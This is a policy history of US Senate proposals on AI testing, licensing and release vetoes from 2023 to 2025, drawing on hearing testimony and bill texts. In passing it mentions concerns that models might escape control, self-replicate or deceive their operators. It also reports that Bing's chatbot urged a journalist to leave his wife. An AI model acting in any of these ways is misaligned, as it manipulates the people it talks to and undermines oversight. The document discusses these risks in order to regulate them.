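In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks by when he expected them. He considered bias, privacy and misinformation to be problems already. Within two to three years, he expected AI to become good enough at science and engineering that people could misuse it on a large scale, especially in biology. He expected loss of control over autonomous systems to come later. He took this last risk seriously but found it too abstract to address directly through policy, and thought that dealing with the nearer dangers would be good practice for it.

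Amodei's main proposal was to require every new model to pass a set of safety tests before release. Independent bodies and the government's national security experts would carry out some of the tests. Companies would also test at regular checkpoints during training, so that they could find dangerous capabilities before training went too far. The first tests would cover misuse in biology, computer hacking and radiological materials. The government could later add tests for other concerns, such as child safety and a model's ability to escape control.

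AI companies had already promised some testing in their White House commitments. Amodei wanted a law that applied to all models and required them to meet a standard. He accepted that this might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that the slowdown might be necessary. Ideally, though, companies would race to be the first able to deploy the next generation of systems safely.

Amodei acknowledged a weakness in his plan. The tests are supposed to make it safe to release a model, but developers cannot easily discover everything a model might do wrong without first releasing it to large numbers of users. He told the senators that without better measurement, the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp". He therefore asked for public money for measurement research, some for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement,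 and some for a proposed National AI Research Resource, which would help a wider range of researchers study the risks.

Blumenthal, thinking of the graduate-student testers, asked whether a law should set qualifications for the people who test models. Amodei agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise, but he cared more about being able to change the tests. He asked the senators to imagine inspecting aircraft a few years after the invention of flight. Inspectors would keep learning new reasons why planes crash, and they would need a way to update the rules almost automatically.

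Amodei suggested NIST as the overseer in writing. At the hearing, he said he was "very agnostic" about whether Congress created a new agency or gave existing ones more authority, as long as Congress acted fast. NIST writes standards and has no power to keep a product off the market, so Congress would have to grant that power under either arrangement. Russell and Bengio both considered a new agency essential.

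Amodei also wanted the United States to secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the trained models on companies' servers. Companies like his own would have to meet strict cybersecurity standards, because a thief could copy a model that cost many millions of dollars to train. He argued that securing the supply chain would give the country time to regulate its own companies strictly without losing its lead.

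Hawley asked whether the government should restrict components made in China. Amodei said he knew little about that issue and worried more about American products ending up in the wrong hands. He was also worried about Taiwan, because a very large fraction of AI chips pass through it. He thought moving chip production to the United States would take five to seven years, and he expected the dangerous biological capabilities to arrive sooner than that.

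### Why recall came second

When Blumenthal asked about Russell's termination mechanism, Amodei supported it but said he would rather never need it. In the best case, tests would detect a danger and the government would stop the model before it harmed anyone. A recall can limit the damage from a chatbot that defames people, but it can't help those who fall ill after a chatbot has helped someone release a dangerous pathogen.

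But because measurement was still immature, Amodei expected that at least once, and perhaps repeatedly, a model would pass its tests and then turn out to be unsafe. The government would then need some way of "recalling things" or modifying them. Allowing a company to modify a model is milder than the compulsory withdrawal that Russell wanted.

### Releasing powerful models openly

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so any decision to stop it must come before release. Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, gave the spread of open-source language models as a reason to act quickly, because it would make enforcement increasingly difficult.

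Bengio told the subcommittee that training a large model could cost a hundred million dollars, but that anyone who downloaded one could cheaply adapt it to a new task, such as trolling. He said the immediate solution was to stop releasing more of these large models. Only a few companies could make them, so the government knew whom to regulate. He had supported open source throughout his career and thought only a tiny minority of open code was dangerous. For that minority, he repeated AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's question of whether anyone would allow open source for nuclear bombs if the bombs were software. Bengio also wanted universities to set up ethics boards to review AI research, because a rich bad actor could use their published code to train something much larger.

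Amodei was more moderate about the models of 2023. He thought the benefits of small and medium-sized open models might outweigh their risks, and that the open models released so far posed relatively limited dangers. But he worried that open models were getting bigger. A company that runs its own model can watch how people use it, cut off a user or change what the model will do, but it loses these options once it publishes the parameters. He wanted advocates of open release to show how they could publish a model whose guardrails users could not easily remove. He also thought "open source" was the wrong term, because it suggests small developers improving one another's code, whereas these models came from organisations spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

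Anthropic sells access to models it keeps on its own servers, so restrictions on open models would hold back some of its competitors. This is a reason to check Amodei's argument, but it does not refute it. Bengio, who did not run an AI company, reached a stricter conclusion. Opponents of licensing dispute that the dangers of open models justify restricting them.

Russell added that a company selling enriched uranium in supermarkets would still be responsible for a bomb made from it, even if the label advised customers not to keep too much in one place. He thought the open-source community should consider whether it ought to be liable in the same way.

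### How the three proposals compare

The witnesses supported much of one another's testimony. Russell backed licensing and third-party testing, Bengio endorsed Russell's immediate priorities before adding his own, and Amodei accepted recalls. The table shows what each emphasised.

| | Russell | Bengio | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers intervention | A system does something on a list of unacceptable behaviours | Someone seeks access to a highly capable system, or a system passes a computation threshold | A company reaches a training checkpoint or wants to release a new model |
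| When it happens | Mostly after a violation | Before training, before deployment and during use | During training and before release, with recall if the tests prove wrong |
| Who carries the burden of proof | The provider, who must also show that a violation will never recur | The developer, who must show that a powerful system is convincingly safe | The developer, whose model must pass the required tests |
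| What is left out | A test that could show compliance before release | The threshold, and the evidence that would count as convincing | The pass mark, and who would have the power to refuse a release |

Suppose a company is building a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen. Under Bengio's plan, the company would need a licence and a documented safety analysis before it began training. Under Amodei's, biosecurity experts would test the model before release and could block it if their questions revealed the danger. Russell's recall rule would take the model off the market once the authorities learned that it had given such guidance to a user.

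Bengio and Amodei both put the burden on the developer, but they demanded different things. A model could pass Amodei's tests simply because the testers had missed a problem. Bengio wanted positive evidence that a system is safe, which he said no developer of advanced AI could provide in 2023. Amodei's plan was therefore easier to carry out, while Bengio's would have given more protection against dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

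### The biological forecast and how it fared

Amodei's urgency came largely from one study. Over six months, Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts examined whether AI could fill in the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, which require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. They found that 2023 models could fill in some of them, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei only outlined the results and offered senators a private briefing on the details, so the public could not check the results.

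Extrapolating from this, Amodei told the subcommittee there was a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would fill in all the missing pieces, enabling many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. His prepared statement says this would happen if nobody put appropriate guardrails in place, a condition he left out of his opening remarks. Near the end of the hearing, he named 2025 and 2026 as the years to prepare for, with some chance of 2024.

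He based the extrapolation on the growth of three factors, which he multiplied together as a rough measure of an AI system's power. The number of chips used in training was growing two- to fivefold a year, the speed of chips was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of algorithms was doubling every year. Multiplying these rates gives growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or about 180 to 8,000 times over three years. Even an exact figure would not measure how much better a model would be at helping a beginner grow a virus.

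An experiment in the summer of 2025, two years after the hearing, tested part of this forecast. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks involved a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

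The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The models often gave the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The models seemed to help a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the internet group. Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical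 task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. Before the trial, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. They greatly underestimated how hard the work is for a beginner, with or without a chatbot.

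These results count against the strongest reading of Amodei's forecast, because the leading models of mid-2025 did not fill in all the missing pieces for novices. The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, so classifiers cannot explain the result. Real attackers would also face work that the participants did not, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project.

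The forecast could still have been right about other people or later models. Amodei spoke of a wider range of actors, which could include trained biologists who lack one particular skill, but the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. His forecast also ran until July 2026, nearly a year after the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI could do. Amodei was forecasting a capability, so the number of actual attacks would not settle whether he was right either.

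### Where Bengio and Amodei stand now

Bengio returned to the Senate in December 2023 for a forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios". To show senators how fast the technology was moving, Bengio (2023) noted in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten. He later signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, whose organisers imagine national licensing under an international body, similar to what he had proposed in 2023.

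Amodei still wants compulsory tests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he argued that President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and require tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In 2023 he had said only that tests could measure whether a system might escape control. In 2026 he also wrote that governments might need more aggressive regulation if AI became more threatening.

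In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, with similar gains in biology. Alongside the essay, Anthropic published a framework for regulating the most advanced AI and called for binding audits, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook for the AI age*.

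He has repeatedly argued that regulation should spare smaller companies that are not working on the most advanced systems, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. He has also insisted that people looking for evidence of danger be honest enough to recognise evidence of safety. In September 2026 he called for the whole industry to slow down. In 2023 he had described a slowdown only as a possible result of strict tests.

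## The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of September 2023

On 8 September 2023, about six weeks after Russell, Bengio and Amodei testified, Blumenthal and Hawley announced a *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. Blumenthal called it the first "tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI, according to Inside Privacy, a blog run by the law firm Covington. Blumenthal's office published the text, which has five headings and about 500 words. The framework outlined a future bill and had no legal force.

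Hawley, who had not mentioned licences in his opening statement in July, now put his name to a document that began with them.

### The five parts

The licensing rules covered companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. These companies would have to register with a new independent oversight body. To get a licence, a company would have to supply information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance, and reporting of adverse incidents.

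The oversight body could audit companies seeking licences and work with other enforcers. The senators suggested considering giving state attorneys general enforcement powers too. The body would also report on technical developments and on AI's economic effects, including effects on jobs. Its staff would have to follow strong conflict-of-interest rules, because the senators worried about regulatory capture and about officials moving between the agency and the industry.

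The text blurs the difference between registration and licensing. It requires companies to "register" and lists conditions for a licence, but it does not explicitly make operating without a licence illegal or give the body power to refuse or revoke one. Readers at the time assumed that a licence would be required. The law firm Crowell & Moring, for example, told clients in *Oversight of AI* (2023) that companies would have to register and "pursue a license". The senators probably meant this, since a condition has little force if nobody can turn down a company that fails to meet it.

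The framework's legal accountability provisions would let the oversight body and private individuals take action against a company whose AI breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other legally recognised harm. Section 230 would not protect AI companies. The senators also wanted Congress to directly prohibit sexually explicit deepfakes of real people made without their consent, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and election interference.

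To protect national security, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed using export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia, other adversaries, and countries that commit gross human rights violations.

The transparency rules would require developers to tell users and business customers about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety. Independent researchers would get the data they needed to evaluate models. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system, and providers would have to watermark deepfakes or disclose them by other technical means. The oversight body would run a public database of models and serious incidents.

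The last part dealt with consumers and children. A company using AI for consequential decisions would have to tell the people affected, who could ask for a human to review the decision. Consumers would control how AI systems used their personal data. The senators also proposed "strict limits" on generative AI involving children, but did not say what these were.

### Where the ideas came from

At the end of a hearing on the framework on 12 September, Blumenthal said he could "tie the proposals to specific comments made by Sam Altman or others", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. This is good evidence that testimony influenced the framework. But he did not go through the proposals one by one, and the framework's text contains no attributions, so for most proposals the record shows only who had raised the idea earlier.

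| Part of the framework | Who had raised it earlier | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for powerful general-purpose models | Altman and Graham in May; Blumenthal, Russell and Bengio in July | Blumenthal's general remark about Altman and other witnesses |
| Licences for high-risk uses | Blumenthal in July, who spoke of "high-risk AI development"; Montgomery in May, who wanted rules for particular uses | Continuity with Blumenthal's list; only a resemblance to Montgomery's view |
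| Testing before deployment | Altman in May; Blumenthal and Amodei in July | Blumenthal's general remark |
| Incident reporting | Blumenthal in July, when all three witnesses nodded | Blumenthal had suggested it himself |
| No Section 230 protection | Witnesses at earlier hearings | Blumenthal said that he and Hawley had acted on this testimony |
| Lawsuits by individuals | Hawley in May; both senators in July | Both senators had argued for it themselves |
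| Enforcement by state attorneys general | Absent from Blumenthal's July list | Blumenthal linked it to his and Hawley's former jobs |
| Watermarks, disclosure and data for researchers | Blumenthal in July | Almost the same items as on his list |
| Export controls | Amodei on the AI supply chain and Hawley on China, both in July | Resemblance only |
| Protection of children | Hawley in July | It matches one of his stated priorities |

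The framework's position on Section 230 has the clearest link to earlier testimony. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the July hearing, Blumenthal said that witnesses had told the subcommittee Section 230 should not cover AI, and that he and Hawley had introduced their bill "based on that feedback". The right to sue came from the senators themselves. Blumenthal told the July witnesses that agencies often become captives of the industries they regulate, and that private lawsuits are a good check on this.

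The framework most closely follows the list that Blumenthal read out before the July witnesses spoke. It omits his limits on AI in nuclear warfare, and it assigns audits to the oversight body without mentioning outside testers. It also leaves out the research into countermeasures that he had separately wanted the agency to fund.

The framework's headings cover three of the four priorities Hawley named in July, but not workers. Blumenthal said at the start of the September hearing that the framework did not deal directly with unemployment, but near the end he said it "very much focuses on treatment of workers". The text supports his first statement, because its only reference to employment is an instruction to monitor it.

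The senators also changed some of the ideas they appear to have taken from witnesses. Altman had not wanted licensing for the models of 2023, but Blumenthal and Hawley gave GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, as their example of a model that needed it. Amodei had proposed tests that models would have to pass, but the framework required a developer only to maintain a testing programme, which it could do even if the results were alarming.

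The framework left out much of the July testimony. Bengio had asked for licences for individuals, a computation threshold and an international treaty, and Amodei had asked for strict cybersecurity standards at AI companies.

### Russell's list and the missing recall

The framework does not list unacceptable behaviours or provide a power to remove a system from the market. It does not mention self-replication, breaking into other computers or advice on weapons, and does not require a termination mechanism.

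The three harms that the senators wanted to prohibit are mostly things that people do with AI, such as making a deepfake of an ex-partner, and the senators wanted victims to be able to sue "perpetrators" as well as companies. Russell's rules were about what a system does, whoever asked for it. The senators' three prohibitions would not cover a model that copied itself onto another company's servers.

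The framework includes the incident reports that Russell's recall would have depended on and a public database to hold them, but it does not include the recall. If a licensed chatbot falsely accused a mayor of taking bribes, the mayor could sue and the incident might go into the database, but the company could keep selling the chatbot.

The oversight body could perhaps have achieved something similar to a recall by revoking the company's licence, a power Altman had asked for in May and Congress could have included in a bill. But that would not necessarily do what Russell wanted. It might stop a company from releasing new models while leaving the old ones on sale, and the framework did not tie the loss of a licence to any particular behaviour.

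Russell's demand that people always know whether they are dealing with a machine did appear in the framework, though it is less clear whether he was responsible. Blumenthal had "disclosure when AI is being used" on his list before Russell spoke, but he had already read Russell's written testimony. Senator Kennedy and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii also had a bill that would have told consumers when a "robot" had produced something and who owned the robot.

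Russell took part in hearings that influenced the framework, and one of his less distinctive requests resembles a line in it, but the record does not show that the senators adopted his most distinctive proposal.

### Releasing a model under the framework

Suppose Congress has enacted the framework without adding any detail. A company has trained a model about as capable as GPT-4 and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot and sell other businesses access to it.

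The company registers with the oversight body and describes the model. It shows that it has the four required programmes, and the body may audit the company. The company gives its customers a plain account of the model's training data, accuracy, limitations and safety, and gives researchers the data they need to evaluate the model. It also tells the chatbot's users that they are dealing with an AI system. If the model can produce deepfakes, the company adds a watermark or another technical disclosure.

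A bank then buys access to the model and uses it to help decide who gets a loan. The bank must tell rejected applicants that AI was involved and let them ask for a human review. Applicants can sue if the model discriminates, and the company reports the problem if it counts as an adverse incident. Export controls might prevent the company from selling the model in China.

Suppose that, before release, the company's testers find that one answer in 200 gives useful help with making a pathogen. The company has done the testing the law requires, but the framework sets no pass mark and does not state that a bad result would block the release. The oversight body would have to work out for itself whether it could object.

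The framework does not define "sophisticated", so a company with a slightly weaker model could not tell whether it needed a licence. It does not specify whether a company must apply before training a model, how long the licensing body has to decide, or what the penalty is for proceeding without a licence. It also does not cover models already on sale, open-weight models, or a hospital that adapts someone else's model for its own use.

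Blumenthal presented the framework as unfinished. He said that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and had circulated it to invite comments (Office of Senator Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*).

### The hearing of 12 September

Four days after the announcement, the subcommittee questioned three witnesses about the framework: Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; William Dally, chief scientist of Nvidia, which designs the chips used to train most large AI models; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University.

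Smith called the framework "a very strong and positive step". He thought licences were indispensable for the most advanced models and the riskiest uses, but that no single agency could deal with every harm. The Food and Drug Administration would still approve medicines, for example, so it would need to learn how to assess AI. Smith also supported "safety brakes", but he used the term differently from the framework. He wanted a way to shut off AI that controls an electricity grid or water supply, like a circuit breaker in a house, while the framework's examples were notices to consumers and human review.

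Senator Ossoff, who had pressed Altman in May on where to set the licensing threshold, asked whether the proposed law should cover only the most powerful models at the time or every model above a fixed level of capability. A fixed level would cover more and more models as they improved, while a rule for only the most powerful would stop covering older models that were just as dangerous as before.

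Smith agreed that this was a hard problem. He said a model like GPT-4 might do 10,000 things well but is fairly easy to regulate because few companies can afford to build one. An academic might build a cheap open model that does only four things well, and one of them could be designing a virus. Smith did not want licences to be so hard to get that only a few big companies could have them. Opponents of licensing raise the same objection. Microsoft would have been one of those companies, and Hawley had said in July that its reported stake in OpenAI was close to 49 per cent.

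Ossoff then asked whether a company would need the licence to train a model, to sell it or to use it. Smith's answer was more specific than the framework. He said that in most cases it should be a licence to deploy, though a developer might also have to tell an independent authority when a training run began and ended. He compared the licence to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification that a new aircraft is safe, which Boeing needs before it can sell the aircraft to United Airlines.

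The comparison depends on knowing how to certify a model as safe, and Russell had conceded that nobody yet had a criterion for the most dangerous systems.

Dally accepted stricter licensing for AI in high-risk sectors and lighter rules elsewhere. He told Ossoff that the dividing line should depend on the application, because a mistake matters much more in choosing a medical procedure than in controlling a building's temperature. He thought the government could effectively regulate only the use of models, since the parameters of even a very large one fit on a USB drive and people could train models in another country. This approach would leave little use for the framework's general-purpose category, because a model like GPT-4 has no single application.

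He also called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "science fiction", arguing that people decide what a program's output is connected to. His written testimony was more cautious, according to Crowell. He wrote that the most advanced models might have unexpected capabilities that are hard to detect, and that nobody should release them before they are safe.

Hartzog called the usual remedies "half measures", including transparency, efforts to reduce bias, ethical principles, audits, assessments and certifications. He considered them necessary but too weak, because they leave the financial incentives as they are and give lawmakers the illusion of having done enough. He also said that companies turn such procedures into box-ticking exercises.

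This applies to the framework's licence, whose conditions are all procedures. Hartzog wanted rules on how companies design AI systems, and legal duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality towards the people affected. He wanted outright bans on some uses, including emotion recognition, predictive policing and biometric surveillance in public places. The senators had used facial recognition as an example of something to license, but Hartzog considered it too dangerous to permit at all. Still, he praised the senators for combining many legal tools. He would not have called the framework's right to sue a half measure, since he had told them that checklists are no substitute for meaningful liability.

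Hartzog came closer to Russell's position than the other two witnesses did. He told Blumenthal, "If you can't make it safe, it shouldn't exist." But he was mostly concerned with what governments and companies use AI to do to people.

Other parts of the framework also drew objections. The same day, Hawley, Klobuchar and two other senators introduced a bill to ban deceptive AI-generated content in elections. Dally warned that banning speech would set a dangerous precedent. Smith preferred to relabel an altered video rather than take it down, although he did not think the Russian government deserved First Amendment protection. Hartzog was also nervous about broad bans on political speech but worried that labels alone would be another half measure.

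On export controls, Dally argued that no country or company controls a choke point in AI. He said customers who could not buy American chips would buy others, and programmers would start writing their software for those. This argument obviously served his company's interests, and it conflicts with Russell's and Amodei's testimony that advanced chips are one of the easiest parts of AI to control. Smith replied that preventing abuse was "the best reason in the world to lose some business". Blumenthal pointed out that a foreign buyer could get around export controls by renting computing power over the internet. He supported Smith's idea, which was not in the framework, that cloud companies should have to know who their customers are, as banks do.

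Hawley said little about licences and spent much of his time on children. He pressed Smith to raise the Bing chatbot's minimum user age, which both men believed was 13, and brought up the journalist whom the chatbot had urged to leave his wife. Smith said that only 20,000 people had access at the time and that Microsoft had fixed the problem by the next day. Hawley did not want children to be "guinea pigs" while companies fixed problems afterwards. Smith said that a licensing obligation was the answer to such worries, and Hawley replied that no such obligation existed.

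### What a licence would have to specify

The executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had already suggested to a House committee in June that a new agency might license AI software. In its comments on the framework, CSET argued that the government must first define the safety, responsibility and harm that it wants companies to address before releasing a product.

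Each of these definitions would fill a gap in the example above. With a definition of safety, the company would know what its tests have to show. A definition of responsibility would divide the duties between the company and the bank. A definition of harm would establish which incidents the company must report. Russell's list was an attempt to define harm, but the senators did not use it.

CSET suggested the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms it was helping to develop, as a starting point. The database would be useful for false accusations and deepfakes, which had already happened many times. Past incidents are a much poorer guide to dangers nobody has yet seen, such as the large-scale biological attacks that worried Amodei.

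The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the framework, called for specific criteria for deciding which systems need a licence in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), and wanted the oversight body to adjust them over time. A fixed computation threshold would not work for long, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. At the rate of improvement Amodei had given the senators, after three years a developer could match GPT-4 with an eighth of the computation, well below a threshold based on the original model.

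The group also proposed a fast-track exemption for systems that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as fraud detection. For the most powerful models, it wanted the licensing body to examine technical safeguards, protection against theft, and dangerous capabilities, including bioweapon design and autonomous replication. The body would thus have tested for two of Russell's concerns before granting a licence, rather than treating them as grounds for a recall.

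The group wanted developers to pay for any harm above $100 million even if nobody could prove negligence. It reasoned that AI changes too fast for courts to settle what a careful developer should have done.

Blumenthal hoped to have legislation by the end of 2023. Kennedy told the September hearing that the Senate was not nearly ready to write a bill that "looks like somebody designed it on purpose", and expected it to move in small steps. A year later, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, still listed the framework as a proposal. By the time Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill on federal oversight of the most advanced systems, the White House favoured minimal regulation, according to the trade publication PYMNTS.

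## Later Senate bills on approval before release

Blumenthal and Hawley's framework did not specify which models would need a licence or whether anyone could refuse one. In April 2024, Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and independent Angus King of Maine answered both questions for a much narrower set of dangers. The senators set out their plan in a letter to the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues working with him on AI legislation (U.S. Senate, 2024).

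### A licence limited to four dangers

The plan dealt only with AI that might help someone develop biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. The senators accepted that AI could also spread disinformation, enable fraud and threaten jobs, but left those problems to other proposals. They also conceded that a determined person could already find much of the dangerous information online, but they worried that a single tool would collect it for people with no expertise.

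A model would need a licence if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and it was either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The computing threshold came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to tell the government about models that exceeded it. The senators expected only future models to need a licence, whereas Blumenthal and Hawley had named GPT-4.

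Companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing hardware would report big purchases to the government and check who their customers were. A developer would notify the overseer before it began training a model, build in safeguards against the four dangers and protect the model from theft. It would need an evaluation of those safeguards and a licence before releasing the model.

Licences would come in tiers. Officials could license a low-risk model for open release, but might restrict a riskier one to vetted customers or limited public use. They would also decide in advance whether a developer could publish a model's parameters.

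The senators suggested four possible regulators without choosing one: the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy, a new agency, or a committee of existing agencies modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for threats to national security.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, praised the plan but thought it too narrow. It argued in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) that an autonomous system might cause a catastrophe even when its users meant well. The four senators were thinking of people misusing AI, as Amodei mostly had in 2023, and their plan did not cover the loss of control that Russell feared most.

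### From a licence to a veto

On 19 December 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), keeps the computation threshold, adds radiological threats to the list of dangers, and drops the licence and its tiers.

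The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, with an authorised budget of $50 million. A Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience would have run it. Eight other agencies, including the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency, would each have lent it at least one employee for a year or more.

The office would have a year to design a test of whether a model made a dangerous attack easier. It would first establish what a person could do without such a model, then look for any increase. The trial by Hong and colleagues similarly compared beginners who had AI models with beginners who had only the internet. But the bill refers only to "a person", and the result could depend on who is tested, because a model that gives beginners little help might still supply the one skill that a trained biologist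 lacks.

A developer would run the test on its own model and send in the results, which is why the sponsors called it a "take-home test" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office. The office receiving the results could ask for more material, but the bill does not mention that office running tests itself. Amodei had wanted outsiders to do some of the testing.

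Once the under secretary accepted a developer's notice, she could open a review and would have 90 days to finish it. She would judge the results against her office's standard scoring guide. If she found that the developer had not done enough to reduce the risks, she could prohibit the release, and would have to explain why. The developer could ask for a second review and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, each with a 90-day limit. A developer that lost both reviews and appealed could wait about nine months for a final decision.

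The bill would have created a veto rather than a licence, because the under secretary did not have to review every model and a company needed no certificate to go ahead if she did nothing. The sponsors promised "a presumption of approval", a phrase that is not in the bill but fairly describes its effect. The bill contains no explicit requirement that a company wait for a review to finish before releasing its model, though the Secretary could have set timelines by regulation.

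The veto still fills the largest gap in the 2023 framework, which set no consequence for a bad test result. If one answer in 200 from a new model gave useful help with making a pathogen, an official could compare the result with the baseline and block the release. Anyone who knowingly released the model anyway could go to prison for up to ten years, and breaking any of the bill's requirements could cost up to $1 million a day.

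The bill's text forbids the under secretary to require this test for any risk other than the listed dangers, so a model's tendency to copy itself or defame people could not be grounds for blocking its release. MIRI's request had not changed the test, although the office would have had to study unforeseen risks and report on them every two years.

The bill would also have required owners of very large data centres to report the centres' locations. The cut-off was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to train a model up to the bill's threshold in about twelve days. Chip sellers and cloud companies would have had to check the identity of foreign customers, as Smith had suggested in 2023.

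Romney hoped the bill would be "a starting point for discussion" for Congress and the incoming administration. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and Congress Docket's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) records no further action. The bill expired when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

### Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, clause by clause

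Blumenthal and Hawley introduced their own bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), on 29 September 2025, two years after their framework. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories, and make developers take part. It would not require a licence or create an independent agency.

**Covered systems.** The bill applies to any AI system trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its purpose. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. This process is slower than the agency rulemaking Russell and Bengio had wanted, and the threshold could easily become outdated as algorithms improve.

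**Covered developers.** The duties apply to anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use. They begin when a developer takes steps to start a training run, whereas the 2023 framework left the starting point open. A hospital that heavily adapted another company's model might also count as a developer.

S. 2938 would require developers to join the programme and give the Secretary whatever she or he needed to run it, which could include the system's code, training data, parameters, and details of its design and training. The 2024 bill would have required its office to write procedures for protecting companies' sensitive information. S. 2938 has no such clause, although anyone who stole the parameters from the department would have the model itself.

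Nobody could deploy a covered system without first meeting these two duties. Deployment includes publishing an open model but not using a model inside the company that made it.

The ban depends on whether the company has cooperated, not on how the model performed. If the department found that one answer in 200 helped with making a pathogen, it would send the company a formal report identifying the risk and could also recommend safeguards. A company that had cooperated fully could then release the model unchanged. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* described a ban on deployment until a model met the bill's "required safety criteria", but the bill contains no such criteria.

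The department might have more leverage than this suggests, because the bill does not define "participate". Officials could argue that a company has not participated until testing is complete, or keep asking for documents. The company could reply that the bill only requires the programme to "offer" testing. A court might have to settle this, and meanwhile a cautious company would probably wait to release its system.

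**Penalties.** Under S. 2938, refusing to participate or deploying a system without complying would bring a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. The 2024 bill capped fines at $1 million a day. S. 2938 includes no prison penalties.

The department would have 90 days to set up the testing programme. The bill does not delay the developers' duties until then, so for up to three months companies might have to join a programme that did not yet exist. Testers would try to get round a model's safeguards as skilled attackers would. The department would also arrange independent assessments where feasible.

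The tests would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", a much wider category than the dangers in the 2024 bill. It includes loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, deception of a system's operators, and serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets. Some definitions are very broad. For example, loss of control includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that replied in English after its operator had told it to use French would technically qualify. This breadth is mostly a nuisance in a programme that collects data, but it would matter a great deal if such an incident could block a release.

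Within 360 days of the act's passage, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for lasting federal oversight, and update it every year. The plan would recommend standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements" based on the test results, and could propose a new agency. The programme would also develop options, including nationalisation, for dealing with artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines partly as AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks.

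**Expiry.** The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

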